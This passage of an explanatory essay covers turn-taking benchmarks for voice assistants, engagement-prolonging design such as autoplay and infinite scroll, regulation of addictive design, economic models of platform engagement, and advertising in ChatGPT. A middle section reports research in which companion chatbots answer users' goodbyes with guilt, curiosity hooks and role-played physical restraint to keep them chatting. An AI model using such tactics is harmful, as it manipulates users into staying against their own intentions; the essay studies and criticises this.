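Other parts of ChatGPT, including its conversation display and some analytics and safety systems, still need separate messages, so a server divides the overlapping speech into turns afterwards. Uberti and Malkani explain that a brief "mm hmm" from the assistant should not necessarily become a separate message. An analyst reading the transcript may then see that a woman kept talking about her friend, but not the sounds that encouraged her.

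### How benchmarks score timing

Full-Duplex-Bench, a 2025 test, plays recorded speech to a model and measures its response in four situations: the user pauses mid-turn, talks long enough that a backchannel would be suitable, finishes a turn, or interrupts. Its main measure is the *takeover rate*, the share of cases in which the model takes a full turn. A good model has a low rate in pauses and a high rate at the ends of turns. Version 1.5 adds cases of overlapping speech, such as when the user says "mhm" or speaks to somebody else while the assistant is talking.

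The table gives some of the results that Chen, Yang and colleagues compiled.

| System | Takes over in a pause | Replies at the end of a turn | Average reply delay | Carries on after a user's "mhm" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi | 98% | 94% | 0.27 s | 6% |
| Freeze-Omni | 56% | 34% | 0.95 s | 80% |
| Gemini Live | 28% | 66% | 1.30 s | 93% |
| DuplexCascade | 14% | 83% | 1.72 s | 78% |
| HiThink Turn | 23% | 96% | 0.63 s | 96% |

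Moshi replied fastest, but it also took over in nearly every pause, so its speed is little evidence that it can recognise the end of a turn. HiThink Turn, a detector added to a conventional pipeline, had the best average across the benchmark's rates. The first three rows come from earlier papers, and Google's current Gemini Live may behave differently.

Thinking Machines reports a delay of 0.40 seconds for its model, against 0.57 for a Gemini Live model and 1.18 for OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2, both at their lowest reasoning settings. The Thinking Machines model scored 77.8 out of 100 on the overlapping speech of version 1.5, while the other two scored 54.3 and 46.8. The company did not publish its model's takeover rate in pauses, so the figures do not show how often it interrupts someone who has paused to think.

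A system that avoids interrupting people may be slower to reply. *CounselPlex* (Kim, Godiva and Ro, 2026) trained PersonaPlex, an Nvidia model built on Moshi, on synthesised counselling conversations. After half a second of silence, the resulting model can generate a short note about the person's underlying problem, such as "bereavement", which it uses to interpret what they say later. PersonaPlex took over in 58.4% of synthetic pauses and 66.2% of pauses from real conversations, compared with 6.6% and 21.3% for CounselPlex. But CounselPlex's average delay at the end of a turn was 0.99 seconds, compared with 0.07 for PersonaPlex, and it produced no backchannels.

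The notes seem to account for little of that delay, because a version of PersonaPlex trained on the same conversations without the notes already took 0.92 seconds. On a five-point scale, language models gave CounselPlex's replies 2.69 and that version's replies 2.46. The models rated only text, so their scores don't indicate whether a person in distress would find the slower pace considerate or cold.

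Measured takeover rates can depend heavily on the test. On M3-DuplexBench, which uses recordings of real English conversations, Moshi took over in 25.5% of pauses, compared with 98% on the older test. Part of the difference arises because Fukuda and colleagues count only speech that begins during the pause or just before it, whereas the older test can also count speech that was already under way. Moshi also distinguished the ends of turns from pauses better when it received what both speakers had said before. Its takeover rate was then 54 percentage points higher at the ends of turns than in pauses, compared with 2.5 points higher when it received only the current utterance.

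Fukuda and colleagues also compared when each model replied with when the person in the recording had replied. Moshi-RL, a version of Moshi with further training, answered after 0.58 seconds on average, and a model called BayLing-Duplex after 1.67 seconds, but both differed from the human's timing by about 1.4 to 1.5 seconds on average. DuplexCascade took over in only 0.3% of pauses, but it needed 4.9 seconds to reply and did not respond at about 30% of turn ends.

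How often a model takes its turn also depends on the kind of conversation. J-Moshi, a Japanese model, took its turn in 31.5% of cases in casual talk and 77.9% in question answering. This fits the rules of Sacks and colleagues, since a question, unlike a remark, obliges the other party to speak. But the question-answering recordings used synthetic speech, which may have made the ends of turns easier to detect.

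### When a faster reply is not a better one

A quick answer may help people feel that the other party is paying attention. Meyer cites a study of informal conversations in which faster responses went along with stronger feelings of connection and more enjoyment. The study was correlational, and people who already like each other may answer faster. It also looked only at conversations between people.

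OpenAI had human raters hold matched conversations of five to ten minutes with GPT-Live and with its older Advanced Voice Mode. The raters preferred GPT-Live-1 75.7% of the time, according to *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. The comparison covered turn-taking and interruptions, but GPT-Live also had a stronger model behind it, so the raters may have preferred it partly for its better answers. Its best version scored 84.2% on a test of graduate-level science, against 45.3% for Advanced Voice Mode. OpenAI published no delay figures and no comparison with other companies' assistants.

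To isolate the effect of delay, researchers would have to vary the wait while keeping the assistant's words and voice the same, then measure whether users completed their task, trusted the answer and felt satisfied. Those outcomes could differ, because an instant reply may feel pleasant but be wrong, or may stop a user from adding a detail that would have changed the advice.

Published benchmarks show that extra time can improve accuracy. At its lowest reasoning setting, GPT-Realtime-2 replied after 1.18 seconds and scored 37.6% on Audio MultiChallenge, a test of reasoning and instruction-following in spoken conversation. At its highest setting, it took 1.63 seconds and scored 48.5%. Thinking Machines found a similar benefit from its background model, which raised the score on a set of spoken reasoning problems from 75.7% to 96.5%. Most people would presumably wait another half-second for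 a better chance of a correct answer to a question about medication.

A delay can also suggest something unintended. Meyer notes that between people, an unusually long gap after a request may express reluctance. A user might interpret an assistant's silence the same way, even if the assistant is slow only because a search is taking time. The assistant can prevent this by saying "Let me check", but the same phrase would interrupt a user who had paused to find a word.

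Users have some direct control over when GPT-Live speaks. They can ask it to stay quiet and listen, and paying users can choose how long the background model reasons before it answers.

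## Who decides whether the session goes on?

Every session reaches points where it could end, and the design determines whether the user has to act to continue or to stop. Someone who reaches the end of a page of search results has to click to see more. With autoplay on, the next episode starts by itself, so the viewer has to act to stop watching. Designers can therefore change how long people stay without changing the recommendations.

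### Autoplay, endless feeds and notifications

| Device | If the user does nothing | What stopping takes |
|---|---|---|
| Page of results | Nothing more appears | Nothing |
| Autoplay | The next item starts | Pressing a button in time, or changing a setting |
| Infinite scroll | The current item stays on the screen | Choosing a stopping point in a feed that has none |
| Notification | An invitation to return stays on the phone | Ignoring each one, or turning them off |
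| Assistant's closing offer | The conversation ends | Leaving a question unanswered |

Autoplay resembles the conversational rule, described by Sacks and colleagues, that a speaker may continue if nobody else starts talking. The viewer has a few seconds to stop the next video, and the software treats no response as permission to play it. However, a viewer who doesn't respond may be asleep, whereas people who stay silent in a conversation are usually still listening.

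Infinite scroll leaves more of the decision to the user, who still has to swipe. But it loads new items before the user reaches the bottom, so the feed never ends. *Beyond transparency the DSA takes on addictive design*, a Tilburg University publication, calls this an absence of "stopping cues". A user who meant to unwind for half an hour gets no signal from the feed when the time is up.

Brennan Schaffner and colleagues at the University of Chicago tested autoplay with 76 American Netflix users. Turning it off reduced average session length and average daily viewing time. The participants disagreed about whether the feature did more harm than good. The default therefore affects behaviour, but the experiment doesn't show how much people would choose to watch on reflection. Autoplay may suit someone who is ironing and doesn't want to reach for the remote, but it may also lead someone who had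 planned to go to bed to keep watching on impulse. Economists have modelled this conflict between plans and impulses.

People may also stay because of what comes next rather than because it starts automatically. *WatchLens* (2026) describes a research platform that can separate these causes. Its case study changes only the policy for the page where a video plays, and keeps the feed, the pool of videos and the interface the same. The software records how many videos a person watches in a row without returning to the feed. Ten videos watched in a row this way make as long a session as ten picked separately from the feed, but the person makes far more choices from the feed in the second case.

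Notifications reach users after a session has ended. In a two-week experiment with 237 smartphone users, Nicholas Fitz and colleagues delivered some participants' notifications in three batches a day. These participants reported better moods and more control over their phones than people who received notifications as usual. Participants who received none gained few of these benefits and felt more anxious about missing out. So the timing of notifications can matter as well as their number, and silencing them all may not be the best remedy.

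Many platforms also offer screen-time reminders. The European Commission considers TikTok's ineffective because they are easy to dismiss and add little friction, according to IT-Online. But in a randomised experiment by the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, people who could set limits on their future screen time used their phones substantially less. They chose their limits in advance, whereas a reminder appears when someone is already watching.

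### Saying goodbye to a companion app

Some people say goodbye to a chatbot before they leave, which they don't do with a feed. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what happens after a goodbye on companion apps, which market their chatbots as friends, partners or confidants. It first reports that users said goodbye in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations with the wellness app Flourish. The share rose with the number of messages and passed half in the longest conversations. An app that responds to goodbyes with a plea to stay will therefore reach its most engaged users most often.

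The researchers then audited six popular apps. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o play a user for four exchanges, sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the reply. They repeated this 200 times per app. Two coders looked for six tactics, including guilt, hints of something the user would miss, and role-played physical restraint.

PolyBuzz used at least one tactic in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.ai in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. The average across these five was 37.4%. Flourish, a public benefit corporation, used none.

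The audit shows that the pleas are common, but it can't show why. De Freitas and colleagues point to the apps' income from subscriptions, purchases and advertising, which gives companies a reason to prolong use. But a company may not have written the pleas itself. Character.ai hosts millions of characters created by its users, and a language model may imitate clingy characters from its training data. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) lists such data, commercial incentives and training for engagement among the possible causes of harmful behaviour.

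De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect of the replies in an experiment with 1,161 people. Each person chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion built on GPT-4, and then had to say goodbye. Jessie answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies from the audit. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

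| Reply to the goodbye | Time stayed | Further messages | Intention to quit the app (midpoint 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 s | 0.23 | 46 |
| Has "one more thing" to say | 98 s | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 s | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 s | 1.46 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 s | 0.98 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user | 42 s | 0.93 | 70 |

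The paper's headline result is that such replies raised engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. The averages in the table give a ratio nearer 16 for messages and about 6 for time. Both ratios are large partly because people who received a neutral farewell hardly stayed. The most effective reply added 82 seconds and between three and four messages.

In 75.4% of 250 conversations in which the participant wrote back, the person said again that they were leaving. Many stayed polite. After a Jessie chatbot refused to let go, one person told it that they might talk again after 8 p.m. Others were angry and wrote back mainly to object. Such messages count as engagement in a log, even if the person is complaining about the chatbot.

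The "one more thing" reply worked by making people curious. In another experiment with 1,160 people, it raised curiosity after a 15-minute chat from 52 to 68 on a 100-point scale, while enjoyment stayed at about 57. It worked just as well after five minutes as after fifteen.

Two features of the experiment limit what can be concluded from these numbers. First, participants said goodbye because they were told to, and someone who actually needed to leave might react differently. Second, a neutral farewell closes the conversation, while "I want to say one more thing" invites the user to ask what it is, hear the answer and respond. Part of the increase in messages therefore comes from ordinary conversational manners, which is also why the tactic works.

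The last column of the table matters most to a company. The clingy and coercive replies made people much more inclined to quit, but the "one more thing" reply had no significant effect, even though people recognised it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell. An A/B test that counted messages and short-term departures would probably favour that reply, so a companion could end up using such replies without anyone at the company intending to manipulate users. However, people were only stating their intentions about a fictional app, and months of such replies might still drive them away.

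Leaving a companion chatbot for good can be hard even when it doesn't plead with the user to stay. Knox and colleagues describe reports from Replika users who felt guilty about deleting or neglecting their chatbots, and argue that companions lack the natural endings of human relationships. They present the resulting harms as hypotheses to test. They also mention an alternative from the Tamagotchi, a 1990s digital pet. Some well-kept pets found a partner and moved away, which gave their owners a happy ending. Such an ending would suit a user who is ready to move on but could distress others.

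### Offers of more help

General assistants often end an answer by offering to do something else. Suppose the woman asks for a soup recipe for her recovering friend. The assistant could finish with "Would you like a shopping list?" or with "There's one ingredient that ruins this soup for most people. Want to know which?" Both are questions, so by the rules of conversation she has the next turn. But the shopping list is an extra she may not want, while the warning about the ingredient belongs in the recipe.

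Companies defend follow-up offers as a way to help people finish tasks. An offer to turn a recipe into a shopping list, for example, can help someone who didn't know the assistant could do that. In August 2025, OpenAI introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions and wrote that it cares less about time spent in ChatGPT than about whether people leave having done what they came for. That is a reasonable standard, but applying it requires knowing what people came for, which a company can't learn by counting messages.

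An A/B test that removed closing offers for some users could provide better evidence. If the offers help, users who see them should finish more tasks, or finish them with fewer return visits, and should still say the next day that the extra exchange was worthwhile. If the offers only prolong use, the number of messages will rise without these benefits. The share of users who accept the offers is a poor test. In the farewell experiment, everyone in the coded sample who replied to "one more thing" expressed curiosity, but the message did not make people expect to enjoy the conversation more.

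Testing teasers requires a more specific comparison. One group could get the warning about the ingredient in the recipe itself, and another only after answering the question. If both groups make equally good soup and the first sends fewer messages, the teaser only delayed the information. But a complete first answer can be too long, and on a complicated subject some people would rather choose which part to hear next, so users should also be asked which version they preferred.

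Some assistants also start conversations. Business Insider reported in July 2025 that Meta was training customisable chatbots to send unprompted follow-up messages. A bot could write only within 14 days of a conversation the user had started and in which they had sent at least five messages. If the user did not answer the first follow-up, the bot had to stop, whereas autoplay continues unless the user stops it. Meta said the messages would let people continue exploring topics that interested them. But a user may send five messages because the topic matters to them or because the bot keeps misunderstanding the question.

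### Regulators and courts

The European Union has approached these devices mainly through the Digital Services Act (DSA), its law on online platforms. The act requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create and to take effective measures against them, though it does not use the term "addictive design" (European Parliament's Members' Research Service, 2026). On 6 February 2026, the Commission made a preliminary finding that TikTok had failed to meet this requirement. It named infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender, and said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how much time minors spend on the app at night.

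Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that the Commission argued a constant supply of new videos could put people into "autopilot mode". The Commission suggested that TikTok disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender. TikTok called the findings "categorically false" and promised to contest them. A fine could reach 6% of ByteDance's worldwide turnover.

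In July 2026 the Commission reached similar preliminary findings on Facebook and Instagram, again over infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations, according to MediaPost's *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *EU*, put Meta's possible fine at up to $12 billion. The Commission issued a further preliminary finding against TikTok on 6 November, according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). This finding concerns what the feed recommends, while the February one also covers the features that keep the feed running. By early December 2026, the Commission had announced no final decision in any of these proceedings.

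In the United States, the main test so far has come from a private lawsuit. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury held Meta and Google's YouTube liable for harming the mental health of a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. In June the judge refused to overturn the $6 million verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). Meta appealed in July and YouTube followed within days (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). Meta disputes that it designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being. The verdict concerns the harm that whole services did to one person, so it provides little evidence of how autoplay or any other single feature affects the average user.

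The Digital Fairness Act, a draft consumer law that the European Commission published on 11 November 2026, would deal with the devices more directly and cover traders well beyond the largest platforms. This proposal and the KIDS Act, a recent proposal to protect children online, are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026, *From Buzzword to Legal Category*). The draft also treats continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision" (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*). Consumer law could therefore apply to a design that distorts a person's choice to stay, even if the person buys nothing.

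Article 17 of the draft covers autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and some interactions with AI. It would mainly require companies to let users turn these features off. According to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026), the Commission considered requiring them to be off by default but rejected this, partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer experience. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, fears that users will again have to work through confusing settings to protect themselves, as with cookie banners. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted these features to be opt-in. The figure does not represent users in general, because these respondents already favoured regulation.

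ITIF (2026), an American technology think tank, objects to classifying these features as addictive. It argues that no clinical evidence shows that they cause addiction, and that a definition based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use could cover books and television. The objection is strongest against the word "addictive". A rule about defaults requires only the weaker claim that a feature keeps people in a session longer than they want. The Netflix experiment supports the claim that the feature lengthens sessions, but not that people stay longer than they want.

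*Addictive online design* (2026), published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre on the same day as the draft, reviews the business model behind such features, the psychology that makes them work and the effectiveness of different policy measures. It also identifies gaps and points of debate. One way to narrow those gaps would be to turn autoplay off for a random group of users, offer them an equally easy way to turn it on, and ask them some weeks later whether they were satisfied with their choice.

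The Digital Fairness Act is not yet law. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU have yet to take positions on it, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). As drafted, it would apply 12 months after entering into force, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. How it applies to chatbots will depend partly on which "AI interactions" the final text covers. An off switch for autoplay is easy to specify, but a companion chatbot's "before you go" is ordinary language, so a regulator would have to judge it by when the chatbot says it and what follows.

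## Why can more engagement leave a user worse off?

A person may watch for longer because the videos are better or because it is harder to stop. The log looks much the same either way, with more videos and more minutes. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models this ambiguity mathematically and compares the platform to a party host whose guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping someone will take it away. Refilling the bowl would probably be the right decision if it held salad.

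In the model, the platform's operators want users to be happy and don't want to waste their time, but they can only observe how long users stay.

### Impulse and reflection

The model divides the user into two decision-makers. *System 1* is impulsive and reacts only to the item just seen. *System 2* is reflective, looks ahead and decides whether to open the app in the first place. Four numbers describe a session:

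- *v* is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested.
- *W* is what the user would gain by spending the same time on something else.
- *q* is the probability that system 2 is still interested after an item.
- *p* is the probability that an item appeals to system 1, in which case the user goes straight on to the next item without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the "moreishness" of the content.

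Suppose the woman whose friend has recovered opens the app to watch cooking videos. While she is interested, each video gains her *v* − *W* on average. After each one there is a 1 − *q* chance that she has had enough, so this phase lasts 1/(1 − *q*) videos on average. She would then like to put the phone down, but she can do so only after a video that doesn't appeal to system 1. On average she watches another *p*/(1 − *p*) videos, which give her nothing and cost her *W* each. Adding the two phases gives:

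expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the expected utility is negative, she does not open the app, and both numbers are zero. The table shows four cases with *W* = 1 and *v* = 2.

| p | q | Videos watched | Videos watched after she has had enough | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 14 | 4 | 6 |
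| 10/11 | 0.90 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.95 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

In the first three rows, only the moreishness changes. Her sessions double in length while her utility falls from 10 to 0. In the last row, the videos hold her interest for longer instead, and her session length and utility are both double those in the first row. A platform that compared the last two designs by session length would rate them equal.

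If *p* rises above 10/11, her expected utility becomes negative and she quits. Every increase in *p* up to that point lengthens her sessions, so the platform records its highest engagement from her just before she quits. Kleinberg and colleagues use this to explain why people who delete an app "cold turkey" are often its heaviest users.

A survey after each session could distinguish the two designs. A session of 50 videos would be worth 50 to her with the design in the last row, but about −3 with the design in the third row, because a very long session with that design usually means that she lost interest long before the end. How often people come back is also a clue, since the reflective system decides whether to open the app.

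### What the platform can choose from

A platform can't set *p*, *q* and *v* directly. It changes features it can observe, such as the topic or length of the videos, and these changes affect the three hidden numbers, often together. Kleinberg and colleagues call the set of achievable combinations the *content manifold*. Whether engagement is a good guide to the user's welfare depends on the shape of this set.

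Their Proposition 3.1 covers the simplest harmful case, in which the platform can change only the moreishness. The user is best off at *p* = 0, but sessions are longest where her utility is zero, as in the third row of the table.

Proposition 3.2 covers content that becomes more valuable as it becomes more moreish, as a well-told story might. The value of an item is now *v* + α*p*, where α measures how much value comes with the moreishness. With α = 0.4 and the other numbers as in the first row, raising *p* from 0 to 0.5 increases both the session length and the utility from 10 to 11. Raising *p* further lengthens sessions but lowers utility. Sessions reach their maximum of nearly 24 videos at *p* ≈ 0.93, where the utility is again zero. According to the proposition, the user's utility is highest at some *p* strictly above 0, but the proof shows that this requires α to be greater than *W*(1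 − *q*), which is 0.1 here. If α is smaller, any moreishness makes her worse off.

More engagement can leave a user worse off even when she isn't acting on impulse. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the content with the longest sessions is not the best for the user, it must either be more moreish or hold her interest for longer while giving her less per item. An example of the second case is a ten-part series on a noodle soup that one short video could have explained. A user who wants to make the soup deliberately watches all ten parts, but she would have preferred the short video.

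They also prove that maximising engagement gives users nearly the highest utility available if no content is very moreish and all items have roughly the same value. A library of lectures might meet these conditions, though a platform can't confirm that from session lengths alone.

The model also helps explain why small changes to a feed can have large effects. If a platform mixes two kinds of content at random, the mixture has the average of their parameters. Content with *p* = 0.9 leads to nine unwanted videos per session, but mixing it half and half with content that never triggers an impulse lowers *p* to 0.45 and the number of unwanted videos to less than one. A break reminder works similarly because it is a low-value item that gives the reflective system a chance to stop. Autoplay has the opposite effect because it raises *p*.

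Kleinberg and colleagues extended the model to pages that offer a choice of videos, where any thumbnail may trigger an impulse. If each has a 20% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 67% with five thumbnails and 89% with ten. More thumbnails also give the reflective system better options. In their calculations, a platform that maximised engagement tended to offer more options than was best for the user. They also constructed an example in which having more options made the user better off and led her to watch less, because fear of getting drawn in made her more selective.

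### What the model leaves out

The model has no feedback loop, because its items are independent and the feed does not change in response to the user's behavior. In a real feed, watching one video about an illness leads the feed to show more such videos, which could raise or lower *p*, *q* and *v* within a session. Kleinberg and colleagues leave these changes to future work, along with habits that build up over months.

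The user also has to know roughly what a session is worth to her. Suppose she believes *p* is 0.8 when it is really 0.95. She expects a utility of 6 but gets −9, and she keeps opening the app until she corrects her estimate. The threat of quitting therefore protects her less than the model implies.

The most debatable assumption is that reflective wants are the true ones. Someone may plan to watch two lectures, watch an hour of comedy instead, and be glad of it the next day. Plans can be too strict, and some are based on what a person thinks they ought to want. In the model, unplanned videos have no value. If each one gave the woman half a unit of real pleasure, the ten extra videos in the third row would leave her 5 units worse off instead of 10, and the session would still be worth having.

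### When attention is worth money

Kleinberg and colleagues show that a platform can harm users by mistake. *Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022) instead assumes that companies earn more the longer people stay. Each platform chooses how addictive to make its service. A more addictive service is worth less to a user overall, but once she has joined, each extra minute on it is more rewarding. She takes this into account when deciding which services to join.

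With the functions behind one of the paper's graphs, a user of a single service with no addictive features would spend 0.69 units of attention on it and gain 0.15. If she has plenty of time, the platform does best by making the service more addictive until she spends 1.00 units and gains nothing. The outcome is the same as in Proposition 3.1, but here the platform chooses it knowingly.

Competition helps her only under some conditions. If she has plenty of time, she can refuse to join a bad service and use its rival, which limits how bad either can be. But if she has only 0.6 units of attention to spend, a single platform gets all of it and gains nothing from being addictive. Two platforms would compete for larger shares of the same 0.6 units, so both become addictive. Her gain falls from 0.15 to 0.11, even though she now has two services. This result assumes that a single platform picks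 the less addictive design when both designs earn the same, but that assumption isn't needed if addictive features cost money to develop.

Ichihashi and Kim also consider a legal cap on total screen time. The right cap makes a platform without competitors drop its addictive features entirely. Rival platforms would still compete for the time the cap allows, though a cap can make them less addictive too. Users can't achieve this by limiting themselves individually, because one person's limit gives a platform no reason to change its design.

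Subscriptions seem an obvious remedy, since a company that charges a fixed price gains nothing directly from extra minutes. In the model, subscription services do have no addictive features. Whether users end up better off is a separate question, because the better service also allows the company to charge for it. Consider two platforms and a user who has one unit of attention to divide between them at no cost to herself. With the same utility function as before, the outcomes are:

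| | Free, paid for by advertising | Subscription |
|---|---|---|
| Addictiveness | 0.17 | 0 |
| Value of both services to the user | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Price of both | 0 | 0.31 |
| Net gain to the user | 0.56 | 0.48 |

When total attention is fixed and there are at least two platforms, the user is better off with addictive services, even though the services themselves are worse. She could leave one platform and spend the saved time on another, so each platform has to offer her enough to stay. Addictive services make that extra time elsewhere more rewarding, so the platforms have to offer her more. This result ignores any annoyance from the advertisements.

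Advertising may also give a company a reason to improve its service. *Mechanism Design for Ad-Supported Platforms* (2026) gives an example with a single item in which higher advertising revenue leads the platform to choose higher quality, because serving more people becomes profitable. Like Ichihashi and Kim's result, this shows what can happen under certain assumptions, but is little evidence of how often it does.

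Subscription companies still care about viewing time because customers who never watch are likely to cancel. Netflix introduced autoplay years before it sold any advertising. That could be the kind of mistake that Kleinberg and colleagues describe or a deliberate attempt to keep subscribers, and the feature alone isn't enough to tell which.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

ChatGPT now earns money from both subscriptions and advertisements. Before the first advertising test, OpenAI published its principles in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (16 January 2026). The company promised that advertisements would not influence answers and that advertisers would not see conversations. It also stated, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

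OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a test that began in the United States on 9 February. Adults on the free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month, saw labelled ads, while more expensive plans had none. The system chose ads based on the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and responses to ads. It did not place them near sensitive topics such as health or politics. People on the free plan could turn ads off in exchange for fewer free messages a day.

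The woman should therefore see no advertisement beside an answer about her friend's diagnosis, but she may see one for grocery delivery if she asks for a soup recipe the next day.

A language model now helps choose ChatGPT's advertisements by interpreting what the user wants over several turns, and advertisers then compete in an auction, according to Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026). This selection runs separately from the system that writes the replies, so a delay in the advertising software doesn't hold up an answer (EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026)). The separation makes it harder for an advertiser to influence a particular reply. But even if no advertiser does, a company that compares several versions of its assistant in an A/B test could still favour the one that brings in more advertising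 revenue.

ChatGPT's advertising business has grown quickly. By 21 October, over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and ads were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. In early December, OpenAI's finance chief Sarah Friar said that advertising revenue was running at $3 billion a year after the Cyber Monday sales, up from $2 billion before the holiday period (EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026)). These figures extrapolate from recent revenue to a full year, so a busy shopping week inflates them. OpenAI expects total revenue of about $35 billion for 2026, so advertising is still a small part of its income.

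Ichihashi and Kim's assumption that revenue rises with attention fits a video feed better than it fits ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), most campaigns now pay by the click or aim their bids at results such as sales. Two minutes of conversation about which saucepan to buy may therefore earn a good deal, while an hour about a sick friend may earn nothing. This gives OpenAI more financial incentive to increase the number of conversations about things people buy, and perhaps to prolong those conversations, than to prolong conversations in general.

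OpenAI reported in March that the advertisements had not affected its measures of user trust and that few people dismissed them, but it gave no figures. Outside researchers could ask the same questions from accounts with and without advertisements. Longer answers, more closing offers or more brand names in the accounts with advertisements would be some evidence that OpenAI was not keeping its promise.

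### How much use is unwanted?

All these models assume that people sometimes use a service more than they want to. The economists who ran the screen-time experiment mentioned earlier tried to measure how much more. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook advertisements and asked them to install an Android app that recorded their screen time. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) summarises the results for Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, grouped together as social media.

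The experiment had two parts, one for each part of the definition of addiction. The first is *habit formation*, which means that use today increases use later. To measure it, researchers paid a random group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their social media use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, the group was still using social media 12 minutes a day less than the control group. Habit formation alone doesn't imply harm, since people also form habits they are glad to have.

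The second part is a *self-control problem*, in which people intend to cut down but don't manage it. Another random group received a feature that let them set a daily limit for each app, starting the following day. Using it was optional and earned them nothing, but 89% did. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Participants were also willing to pay $4.20 on average to keep the feature for three more weeks, which they would have little reason to do if they always stuck to their plans.

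Allcott and colleagues then fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that people would use social media 31% less (48 minutes a day) without self-control problems. This is about twice the 16% reduction measured when people could set limits. One likely reason is that people set their limits too loosely, since *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) found them partly unaware of their self-control problems. But the larger figure also depends on the model's assumptions, while the 16% comes directly from a randomised comparison.

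Participants also varied widely around the average. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of them and more than 100 minutes for 13%. Before the experiment, about 42% had said they didn't want to change how much they used their phones.

People can overuse a service this much and still be right to value it. In the second row of the earlier table, 4 of the 14 videos, or 29%, come after the woman has had enough, but the session is still worth 6 to her. Allcott and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They put the loss from overuse at about $20 billion a year in the United States, and cite estimates that individual platforms are worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to American users.

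The effects on well-being were small. The payments raised an overall well-being index by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly through better concentration, and neither treatment had a significant effect on happiness, depression or anxiety. The participants were volunteers, and the researchers guided them through setting their limits, which probably led more of them to use the feature. But the estimate of overuse rose when Allcott and colleagues adjusted the sample to resemble the American population. The study did not cover the TikTok app, and short videos have spread to most platforms since 2020, so the current figure could differ considerably.

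### The case for trusting behaviour

Platforms have good reasons to rely on revealed preferences. People give up other uses of their time when they spend an hour on an app, whereas they give up nothing to answer a survey question. Platforms have plenty of behavioural data, so they can learn the tastes of someone who would never answer a survey. Behaviour is also hard to fake for long, although some people skip videos they like in order to steer their feeds.

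Behaviour also reflects motives that are difficult to list. *Push and Pull* (2024) notes that people give their attention to things to learn, make decisions, earn money or share an experience. It combines these motives in one measure of utility, which researchers can infer from behaviour using platforms' existing methods. A designer who replaced this measure with a personal idea of time well spent might leave out much of what people come for. Users who dislike a service can also leave.

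Parts of this defence are sound. Kleinberg and colleagues' result shows that engagement is a useful guide when content is not very moreish and its value is fairly even. The digital addiction experiment also relied on people's choices, in this case setting a limit and paying for it, so someone who believes in revealed preferences can accept its findings. But one person can choose a 30-minute limit on Monday and a 50-minute session on Tuesday, and an app's log normally contains only the second choice. Treating Monday's choice as the better evidence requires a judgement about the person that can't be derived from the data.

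The argument that users can leave is weaker. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the woman stays as long as her utility is above zero, so her staying shows only that the app is better for her than nothing. A platform could take away nearly all of the 10 units she gained in the first row without losing her.

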